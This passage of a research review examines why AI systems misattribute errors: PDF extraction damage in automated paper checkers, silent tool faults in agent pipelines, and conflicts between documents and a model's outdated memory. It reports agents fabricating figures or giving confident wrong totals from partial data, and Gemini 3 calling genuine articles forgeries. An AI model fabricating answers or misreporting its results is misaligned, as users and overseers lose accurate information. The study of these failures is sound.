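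A missing sidebar or a badly reconstructed table also lowers the score, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that one character in five is wrong. A serious error may also barely affect the score. On a page of 2,000 characters, one changed digit lowers the text score by about 0.05 points, whether it is in a page number or in the total of an invoice. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows through selected examples that current parsers still get numbers wrong on clear pages, but it doesn't report how often.

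Text order, which matters for merged columns, is scored separately. TeleOCR had the best average, 75.1, while GLM-5.3-Flash, which led the main ranking, scored only 60.4. A parser with a high overall score may therefore still put passages in the wrong order.

Some of the lost points come from recaptured pages whose text human reviewers could not reliably check. When the researchers excluded these 83 pages, the scores of 51 systems on recaptured pages rose by 2.3 points on average, and the ranking hardly changed.

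Image quality is also an imperfect guide to whether a particular value is right. Gemini-3.1-Pro changed a clearly readable growth figure from +11% to 112% on an unevenly lit page, but copied it correctly from both the clean and recaptured images.

### How damage becomes an accusation

The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* is the best-documented case of extraction errors causing a model to flag correct text as wrong. It looks only for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations or invalid proofs, and ignores style and novelty. A second run of GPT-5 discards the findings it considers wrong, and further steps sort the rest by type and suggest corrections. The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

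Bianchi and colleagues ran the checker on 1,600 papers from the conference ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. People checked 316 of its findings and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. It found 60% of the 90 planted errors, with a higher rate for mathematics (66.7%) than for cross-references (53.8%).

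One of the false alarms came from the lost root sign that turned a rate of 1/√n into 1/n. For a sample of 10,000, the first is 0.01 and the second is 0.0001, so the damaged formula made the estimate look a hundred times as precise. The checker was right to object to the formula it had received. A model that knew less about statistics might have missed the error, so knowing a subject better can lead a model to make more false accusations when the text is damaged.

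The second run of GPT-5 did not remove this finding. It presumably worked from the same damaged text, so it would have had no more reason than the first run to doubt the formula. A second review does little to catch extraction errors if both reviewers rely on the same transcript.

The misplaced "else" shows the same problem with structure. The algorithm in the paper had the same shape as this one:

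```
if the order is late
    notify the buyer
    if the delay exceeds 30 days
        refund the deposit
else
    send the invoice
```

The indentation pairs the "else" with the first "if", so the invoice goes out when the order is on time. Without the indentation, a reader would naturally pair the "else" with the nearest "if". The company would then send invoices only for orders up to 30 days late, and never for those that arrived on time.

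Bianchi and colleagues don't say how many of the 53 false alarms came from OCR. In one passage, they say the typical causes were unusual notation and OCR errors. In another, they say the cause was mainly OCR, with some cases of incomplete reasoning. They describe two false alarms from OCR and one from notation, so OCR caused between 2 and 52 of them, or from under 1% to about 16% of all 316 findings.

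The share could well be higher for other documents. The researchers chose these three venues partly because they publish single-column papers, which in the researchers' experience cause fewer parsing errors. They also excluded files larger than 10 MB, and older NeurIPS papers because their PDFs were produced differently. The test included no two-column journals or scanned contracts. The 60 papers were also not a random sample of the 2,500, since each had at least one finding that the checker considered potentially substantive.

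This uncertainty also affects the study's best-known result, that errors in published papers are becoming more common. The average number of findings in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the checker saw only the first ten pages, so longer appendices can't fully explain the increase. But the paper doesn't give the precision for each year, so some of the increase could be false alarms.

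Bianchi and colleagues recommend treating each finding as a possible mistake until a person has verified it. They add that OCR problems are usually easy to recognise from the checker's explanation. That was true for researchers who knew the field and could open the PDF, but a client who receives only a list of errors would have much more trouble telling which ones came from OCR.

### Why other checkers have such different false alarm rates

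Lovering and colleagues built a benchmark called FIND, in which financial experts inserted inconsistencies into long documents. GPT-5 found 64% of them. The researchers also examined GPT-5's other suggestions for 50 computer science papers and accepted 136 of 196 as real inconsistencies.

Two other tools check how a paper uses its sources. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that looks up the works a paper cites and checks whether they support its claims. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that writes scientific papers, with automatic checks whenever one agent hands work to another. The table lists their results alongside those of the GPT-5 checker and PhantomLint, which searches papers for hidden instructions.

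| Tool or test | What it looked for | What it worked from | Who judged the findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 checker | Objective mistakes in 60 published papers | Single-column PDFs | The researchers | 53 of 316 findings false |
| FIND, extra test | Inconsistencies in 50 computer science papers | LaTeX | Two of the researchers | 60 of 196 suggestions not accepted |
| sciwrite-lint | Mostly faulty references in 27 papers | LaTeX or PDF | Claude Sonnet | 60% of 379 findings false, 26% uncertain |
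| PhantomLint | Hidden instructions in 3,257 papers | PDF text compared with OCR of the page | The researcher | All 3 findings false |
| ScientistCrew | Errors by AI agents in 5 runs | Data, drafts and text from PDFs | The researchers | 8 false alarms and 85 real errors |

The second row shows that a checker can raise many false alarms without any PDF damage. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed a draft of the FIND paper and calculated from a table that there should have been about 208 suggestions instead of 196. Both numbers were correct, because the smaller one left out 12 errors that were already known. The first two rows are not evidence that PDFs cause fewer false alarms than LaTeX, because the two tests asked for different things and had different judges, and the judges of the LaTeX papers initially agreed on only 68% of the suggestions.

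Experts accepted only 52.5% of GPT-5's suggestions for the financial reports and other documents in FIND, which had mostly gone through conversion software. Damage from the conversion may have contributed to the lower figure. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of conversion, because the researchers replaced many of the documents that converted badly and corrected others by hand, and the subject matter and judges were also different.

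The high rate for sciwrite-lint mostly has another cause, which is its search for cited works. Of its 1,755 findings, 1,334 were that a cited work could not be found, usually in papers supplied as PDFs whose references had no DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. The program then had to search by title, and its simple search often failed or returned the wrong work. This could happen even when the reference was legible. The author would still be suspected of inventing a source, which is more serious than getting a digit wrong. Samsonau took these measurements before improving the search, and another language model gave the verdicts.

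If Samsonau's program can't convert a file, it records a technical problem that doesn't count against the paper. This works only when the program detects the failure, and a conversion that loses a root sign appears to have succeeded.

*PhantomLint* has by far the lowest rate per paper, but this is weak evidence that OCR is reliable, because the tool runs OCR only on parts of the page where the file's text resembles one of ten suspicious phrases, such as "give a positive review". It then compares the OCR result with the text in the file. OCR could have failed on every other passage without causing an alarm. In a different collection of 119 documents, 113 of which contained hidden instructions, the tool found all 113 and raised no false alarms. All of its findings were correct in that collection and none were in the first, mainly because the first apparently had no hidden instructions to find.

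ScientistCrew's checks look for errors by AI agents rather than human authors. One check requires every quotation from a conference paper to appear word for word in the text extracted from the paper's PDF. It rejected exact quotations because ligatures and line-end hyphens had damaged the extracted text, and it treated every difference as a misquotation. Nguyen and Bagci report eight false alarms and 85 real errors, but they don't say how many of the false alarms this caused. The real errors include tables that were too wide and forms with missing entries. A later check made a related mistake when it reported nine references as altered after an agent had corrected only dashes, an accent and other typesetting details. The researchers changed that check to compare the title, authors, year and other content instead of the exact characters.

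Of the five, only PhantomLint's evaluation gives a cause for every false alarm, and it covers a very narrow task. So we have no general estimate of how often extraction damage leads to a false accusation.

### When the damage ends up in print

Extraction errors can end up in later published papers. In 2025, the news site Retraction Watch reported that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" had appeared in about twenty scientific papers, although no such technique exists. The phrase probably comes from a two-column article published in *Bacteriological Reviews* in 1959. The word "vegetative" in one column stood next to "electron microscopy" in the other, and the software that digitised the article read across the gap.

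Later authors may not have copied the phrase from there. Several of the papers came from Iran, and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy" could have produced the same phrase. Language models may since have helped spread it. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and two colleagues at Queensland University of Technology found that GPT-3 completed passages from the old articles with the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not.

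A model that finds the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in the digitised article from 1959 should blame the extraction, because the printed page never contained it. In the recent papers, the error is in the source. Those papers were published with the phrase in them, so a model that suspected merged columns there would be wrongly blaming its own reading.

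## When a tool returns a wrong value

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps by calling software tools such as search engines, databases and calculators. It often has no document to reread. If a client asks how much a supplier has charged this year, the agent queries the accounting system, and the rows that come back are its only information about the charges.

A tool can fail with or without an error message. In an announced failure, it times out, denies access or rejects the query, and returns an error. In a silent fault, it returns a wrong result that looks normal. For example, an accounting system might return only the first 100 of 180 invoices. The agent's total would then be too low even though it added up every figure it received.

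Silent faults also spread further. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of agents that plan long sequences of tool calls, agents that met a silent fault reused the wrong value in a later call in 42.2% of cases. They never did so after an announced failure, because an error message contains no value to reuse. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that performance dropped most sharply under silent faults.

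### Why the result gives so little away

The reply to a misunderstood query can look exactly like the reply to a correct one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example from a commercial people-search service. Its code for vice presidents is "vp", and it expects a range of 51 to 200 employees in the form "51,200". They sent it four queries:

| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
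|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | no filter | 160,884 |

All four replies reported success. An agent that wrote "vice_president" would conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. An agent that put a hyphen in the range would get a count nearly six times too high, because the service ignored the filter. The third reply looks suspicious only when compared with the fourth. A long document usually contains other passages that might contradict an error, but a count is a single number with no surrounding text to check it against.

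Li and colleagues then sent deliberately flawed queries to services from 27 vendors. When a service published its permitted values in machine-readable form, all 111 flawed queries produced error messages. When a service described the values only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. A gateway between the researchers and the vendors produced 110 of the 111 error messages. (The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway.) The results therefore show that any program along the way can catch a bad value if the rules are machine-readable, not that some vendors are more careful than others.

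The agents in the same study rarely recovered from an empty result. In the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, they tried a different value only 11 times and never found the right value. In 41% of those runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

Silent faults are easy to find in public services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent queries containing plausible mistakes to 15 research databases. Eleven databases answered at least one query with a silent fault, and one count was 691 times too large. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific resources that agents can use through the ToolUniverse system. They traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25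 to the software connecting the agent to them, so most arose before the agent interpreted anything. They looked for failures where the documentation already suggested a problem, so the study is better evidence of where silent faults arise than of how common they are.

### How often agents notice

An early study of this problem, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), gave five models 300 arithmetic problems with answers from a broken calculator. Each answer had a changed digit, extra or missing digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and they did far worse than without a calculator. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped a good deal. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

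When the researchers asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's answer, the warning also made the smaller models reject many correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning led models to wrongly reject answers too, mostly because a model miscopied the equation into its reasoning and then attributed the resulting mismatch to the calculator.

Sun and colleagues distinguish three steps: detecting the failure, finding its cause, and choosing a remedy. They tested only detection. The 2026 studies also measure recovery, but they mostly don't test whether an agent blames the right cause.

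In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether agents notice tool faults during longer tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Six models worked on 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. Software between the agent and its tools introduced at most one fault per trial: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a silently altered value. To alter a value, the software might change a number by 20% to 60% or drop an item from a list. A separate model then read the agent's response and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

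The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, and the rate was almost the same for all three kinds of announced failure. When the tool returned a wrong value, they reported a problem in 58.8% of trials. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong. Kraishan measured the 26.8% rate on 306 fault-free trials in which the call under examination had succeeded, so it excludes justified reports of errors that these environments produce on their own.

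An instruction to check the result after every call did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that received it. The result may differ from the calculator experiments because an agent mid-task has to follow a plan as well as judge a result.

Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions of the same models. But Kraishan counted only what an agent wrote, so a reasoning model that noticed a fault without mentioning it would count as having missed it. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

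### What the false alarms imply

If silent faults are rare, most of the alarms from agents like these will be false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tool results are wrong. The agent flags 29 of them, along with about 255 of the 950 correct results, so only about 10% of its alarms are justified.

More generally, if p is the share of results that are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are justified = 0.588p / (0.588p + 0.268(1 − p)).

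If 1% of results are wrong, only about 2% of alarms are justified. For half of the alarms to be justified, 31% of results would have to be wrong.

This calculation assumes that Kraishan's rates carry over to other tools and tasks, and the rates are uncertain even within the study. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate runs from 17.8% to 36.5%, so the share of justified alarms in the 5% case could be anywhere from 15% down to 8%. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of trials, so some of the recorded false alarms may be judging errors.

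We also don't know how many real tool results are wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) ran automatic checks on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools and flagged 0.80% of them, but did not establish which flags were correct. In a separate test with faults based on real incidents, the checks caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values but only 6 of 27 errors inside plausible text, so they may have missed many faults in the recorded responses.

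### How incomplete data becomes a confident answer

Noticing a fault matters mainly because it affects what the agent tells the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases and compared their final answers with the correct ones. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share that ended in a confident wrong answer ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

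Partial data did the most harm, leading to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. One agent gave the total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 when it was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half the rows. When the tool denied access, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted they had no answer in 78.1%. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault had no effect on the result in more than a quarter of the runs where it was triggered.

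The researchers repeated the experiment, keeping the fault at the same point and changing only the tool's reply. Agents gave a confident wrong answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 37% with partial data and still 33% with the message, which means many of its wrong answers must have had another cause.

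Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts the faulty data at first sight and builds its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. More retries would not have fixed the data, because this kind of fault persisted in the experiment. The agent would have had to find the missing rows another way, but it had no reason to try because it had already accepted the data.

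This also explains why an instruction never to invent values helped so little. The instruction reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate rose from 38% to 40%. A second, stronger model that monitored the agent, combined with code that checked the agent's figures against the tool results, reduced the partial-data rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A sum of half the rows passes such a check because it agrees with every row the agent received. The second run of the GPT-5 paper checker had the same difficulty when it reviewed a formula that had already lost its root sign during extraction.

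When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kraishan's result, because they compared each model with and without reasoning and graded its final answer, not whether it mentioned a problem.

Agents are more honest when a tool's status shows that it failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions that it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. When the tool's status was "error", the model never gave a false answer or a false excuse. When the status was "ok" but the value was replaced with a placeholder for redacted text, it gave one or the other in 45.3% of cases. This figure includes answers that presented the placeholder itself as the value, which a user could easily spot.

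Adding one instruction, which required the model to write a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every retrieval result in the experiment was unusable, so we can't tell how often the model would label a good one "FAILED". Most of the faults were also visible in the tool's reply itself, unlike the loss of half the rows from a table.

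### When a second attempt helped

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents the same tasks with clean and with altered tool results. They left the source data unchanged, so an agent could still find the right answer by looking again. In one task, store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result attributed that amount to store A. Checking whether the amount was plausible would not have exposed the error. On 118 tasks, agents built on a GPT model in three frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with clean results, and their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points with altered results.

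Tao and Yin then tested ways for Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its answers, altering only the first relevant tool result. The model succeeded on 89% of tasks with one attempt, and on 100% when it redid each task from scratch and the second answer was used. When it instead received its first answer with an instruction to verify it, the rate was 90%. The automatic scoring probably understates that last figure, because people who graded 20 of the tasks found all the verified answers correct, while the automatic score was 80%. So there is little evidence that one kind of second attempt is better than the other.

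Tao and Yin tested whether an agent's success on a second attempt depends on the tool returning correct data that time. They used 24 tasks on public tables and ran each twice. When the second attempt received clean data, the agent was right in all 48 runs that started from scratch and in 47 of the 48 that reviewed the earlier work. When every relevant value was altered, it was wrong in all 96 runs.

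Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which any tool result could be altered. In 101 of them, the agent checked the result and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. The other 23 trials each included at least one unaltered check, but automatic matching found the correct answer in an unaltered check in only one of them. The agents therefore seem to have failed mostly because they lacked good evidence, and there is little sign that they ignored it when they had it.

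### Taking the decision away from the model

A silent fault that persists gives the same wrong value every time, so repeating the query is useless. In the experiments by Dip and colleagues, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with such a fault, and in 74.4% when the software sent every query twice. Asking a different question can expose the fault, however. For any two conditions A and B, a correct database must satisfy

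N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose the accounting system holds 120 invoices from this supplier, 30 of them unpaid. If the system ignores the "unpaid" filter, it returns 120 for the unpaid invoices, 120 for the others and 120 for all of them. Since 120 + 120 is not 120, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Dip and colleagues built this check into SilentGuard, a system that runs in the harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. They compared three ways of acting on a failed check with having no check at all. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong in runs with a silent fault, for the open-weight models and for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

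| What the harness does when the check fails | Seven open-weight models (average) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warns the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warns it and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withholds the value | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With the warning, the open-weight models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they usually gave the number anyway. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" changed this for some models, but others still gave a wrong count in up to 59% of runs. A general instruction to be cautious, without the results of the check, left 73.3% of answers wrong, so the models needed both evidence of a fault and permission not to answer.

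In other kinds of task, agents also carry on after seeing a reason to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline or ask about. When the reason to stop came up during the work, 74% of failures to stop happened after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result. Models did worst on pairs with conflicting evidence, handling both tasks correctly in only 28% of them on average.

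Withholding the value works because the model no longer has to decide whether to trust it. The harness accepts only counts that pass the check, and after two rejected answers it reports that the count cannot be determined. On fault-free tasks, the open-weight models' accuracy stayed at 84.9%.

The drawback is that the user usually gets no number. In runs with a fault, 95.8% of the answers were "cannot be determined", and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks met a silent fault, unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

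These rates also depend on the kind of fault. The researchers later wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. It withheld 122 counts, but 43 of these were correct, because a fault can make the check fail without affecting the value the user needs. It also let through 53 wrong counts from faults that didn't make the check fail. For example, a database that treats "unpaid" as "unpaid or disputed" in every query would give totals that add up.

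When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the check themselves, the models became too cautious. Wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the share of correct answers on fault-free tasks dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%.

The harness can do better than withholding a value if it catches the mistake before the query runs. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real databases with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check, agents gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time. Rejecting any parameter missing from the database's published list reduced this to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent got an error it could correct instead of a wrong count with no warning. The check can't detect a wrong value for a valid parameter, so when the documentation for one database gave the wrong date format, every answer was still wrong.

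## When the text contradicts what the model remembers

Even when a document is accurate and the model reads it correctly, it may look wrong because the model's knowledge is outdated or mistaken. Suppose the supply contract adds sales tax at 22%, and the model remembers a rate of 20%. The supplier may have overcharged, or the government may have raised the tax after the model's training. If the tax did go up, the model would falsely accuse the supplier by reporting the rate as an error.

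### The training cutoff

A model learns its facts from text that its developer collected up to a certain date, the training cutoff. Unless the current date appears in its input, the model can only estimate it from its training text, which suggests a date close to the cutoff. But people use models only after the cutoff, often long after. One version of ChatGPT in use in January 2026 had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months earlier. A model is therefore likely to be given text about events that are missing from its training data.

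A model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past the cutoff date its developer states, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). A model can also have learned a new fact and still answer with the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that, in four open-weight models, putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of such cases.

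Developers often state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested how far the stated date's influence extends. They asked models for the current year and had them continue phrases such as "In 2025 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 2025 as past, while "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. The model's implied current year is the first year for which "is" and "will" become more likely than "was". This was one or two years before the cutoff year in eight of 13 models without chat training, and later than the cutoff year in only one.

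The researchers then tried 351 different years in the system prompt of OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained to expect a date there. The model stated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its choice of verbs matched in only 1.7%. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B stated the year correctly every time, and its verbs matched about half the time. Verb choice is a narrow measure, and van Adrichem and colleagues did not test how models judge news. Still, a model that gives the right date when asked may continue to treat recent years as the future.

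### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access to Google's Gemini 3. In a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he reported that the model denied that it was 2025. When he showed it articles and images, it accused him of faking them all with generative AI and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off and turned it on, and the model searched the web and accepted the date. He thought he had been given an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, which may have contributed to the mistake.

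All of Karpathy's evidence reached the model through Karpathy, and a determined hoaxer could have forged every piece. Forgery was a far-fetched explanation, but it fitted anything he could have shown the model, so more articles would not have helped. More worryingly, the model found "giveaways" of forgery in genuine pages, apparently because it had already concluded that they were forged. A model that has decided a contract is wrong could find confirming details in the same way.

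Other users found that neither the correct date nor a search was enough. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, described her experience in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated this as an imagined future. It also doubted that GPT-5 was a real model. It edited her factual newsletter as fiction, and nothing in its suggestions revealed this. In its reasoning, it planned to edit for flow, clarity and "internal consistency". Editing this way could miss a factual error that the newsletter repeated consistently.

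Three months later, a forum post titled *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported the same habit. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 searched, and its reasoning described genuine news reports as resembling "alternate reality or satire". It still named the right person. On another question, it took the correct date in its prompt as a sign that it was being tested. According to the post, it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The earlier Gemini 2.5 had the problem too. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user had shared a picture from a security camera, and the model responded that the year was wrong. These are reports from individual users, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

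ChatGPT made a similar mistake in January 2026. A few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, it told the magazine Wired that the capture had not happened. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by Gary Marcus, reports that ChatGPT blamed the confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", while Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. Their article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), concludes that the mistake came from ChatGPT's decision not to search rather than from its training cutoff.

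One repeated question is weak evidence for that, since two days of news coverage could also have made a search more likely. The two explanations are compatible. The old training data made the event look false, and without a search the model had no newer information to correct that impression. Confidence in outdated knowledge may even be one reason a system doesn't search.

### When the memory is right

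Memory also lets a model catch factual errors, as when the GPT-5 paper checker spotted the overstated dataset size. A model that accepted every surprising statement would miss such errors.

Early studies disagreed about whether models favor the text or their memory. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with wrong ones, and models gave their remembered answers about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the passages explain the difference, because swapping a name leaves other details that still fit the original. The models were also several years apart, which could explain some of the difference.

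Jeripity Venkata gave five newer models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. A false sentence before each question supplied a wrong answer of the right kind. In one version the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer:

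| Model | Sentence alone, obscure facts | Sentence alone, well-known facts | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

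Without the sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so following it often replaced one wrong answer with another. But the models also gave up correct answers. When the prompt only reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it still adopted the false answer on 98% of the questions it had originally got right.

GPT-5.5 may not have believed the sentence. It may have assumed, as a person usually would when given a statement and then a question about it, that the answer should come from the statement. The last column supports this reading, since one instruction brought the three commercial models down to between 6% and 12%. When the instruction was to answer only from the document, all five models followed it. How a model resolves a conflict therefore depends heavily on how it interprets the task, and "check this contract" doesn't specify whether the model should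 rely on the contract or its memory.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got a less reassuring result with longer passages. They told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% when an accompanying passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. But the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. The scoring counted a switch to the passage's answer as an error, even though the passage may have made a good argument for it.

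Memory also interfered in the other direction. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones it agreed with. In a separate test, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer matched the reference answer, "Yes." The answer did say yes, but it also repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. The objection is sensible, but GPT-4o had been asked only whether the answers matched. A model checking a transcript against a strange original could make the same mistake.

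### Which facts should count

A contradiction is weaker evidence of an error if the fact can change. A tax rate, a price or the holder of an office may be different now, but the director of a finished film will not be. As a rough guide, if facts of some kind change at random once every T years on average, the chance that a remembered one is out of date after t years is

1 − e^(−t/T).

If an office changes hands every four years on average, there is about a 27% chance that the model's memory of who holds it is out of date after a gap of 15 months. For a tax rate that changes once a decade, the chance is about 12%. An entirely correct news article that mentions 20 such offices would contradict the model's memory on about five of them. Several surprises in one recent document are therefore no reason to treat it as fiction.

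Models seem able to make this distinction but often don't use it. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) tested models on both stable facts and facts that had recently changed. Smaller models rarely detected a conflict between text and memory, while larger ones detected it but failed to act on their own judgement of whether the fact could change. According to the summary in *BlindToChange* (2026), models considered the possibility of change almost only for facts that had changed, but this reasoning rarely affected the final answer.

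It remains unclear whether models are generally better or worse at accepting new text about changeable facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two earlier studies, one of which had found that such facts were harder to update, while the other had found that they were easier. Each result held up under its original conditions, but neither carried over to the other study's data.

The date of the text also matters. If the contract was signed after the model's cutoff, the tax rate may well have risen since then. If it was signed five years before the cutoff, the model may know the later rate and mistake a correct old one for an error. A recent date should lower a model's confidence in its own verdict. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, was 70% accurate on claims from before 2024 but 49% accurate on the most recent ones. The two sets contained different claims,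 so missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop.

Agreement between sources helps only if they are independent. Ten news sites that reprint one agency report amount to one source, and a contract that states the 22% rate on every page is no better evidence for it than one that states it once. The tax authority's website would be much better evidence, because the supplier has no control over it. Models don't always discount repetition. When Sun, Bai and Dredze repeated a passage several times, the remaining mistakes tended towards the answer that appeared most often.

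### The risk of being deceived

A model that always defers to the text is easy to deceive. In Jeripity Venkata's results, a single false sentence was usually enough. Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that training models to follow supplied text more closely could make them more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Gemini's disbelief was a side effect of training against such attacks. There is no evidence for this, but it would be understandable, since a forged document and a surprising true one can look the same.

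Checking whether a fact can change and whether the text is recent doesn't protect against deception, because a forger can choose a fact that changes and put a recent date on the text. Suppose the client receives a new version of the contract, dated last week, with a different bank account for payments. Companies do change banks, and the model couldn't know about a change that recent, but fraudsters also send contracts like this. Telling a real change from a fraud requires checking with a source the sender doesn't control, for example by calling a phone number already on file.

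A model should also require more confirmation when acting on false text would do more harm or be harder to undo. Gemini 3 could have provisionally accepted Karpathy's date, since discussing an article as if it were 2025 does little harm even if the year is wrong. A payment to a stranger's account is hard to reverse, so a new account number on an invoice needs confirmation even when nothing about it looks suspicious.

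## Weighing the possible causes

Clues to the origin of an error often conflict. A missing symbol is typical of faulty extraction, but the page image may lack the symbol too, and the model may have expected it only because its knowledge is out of date. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how to combine such clues. For each of the four causes,

P(cause | oddity) = P(cause) × P(oddity | cause) / S,

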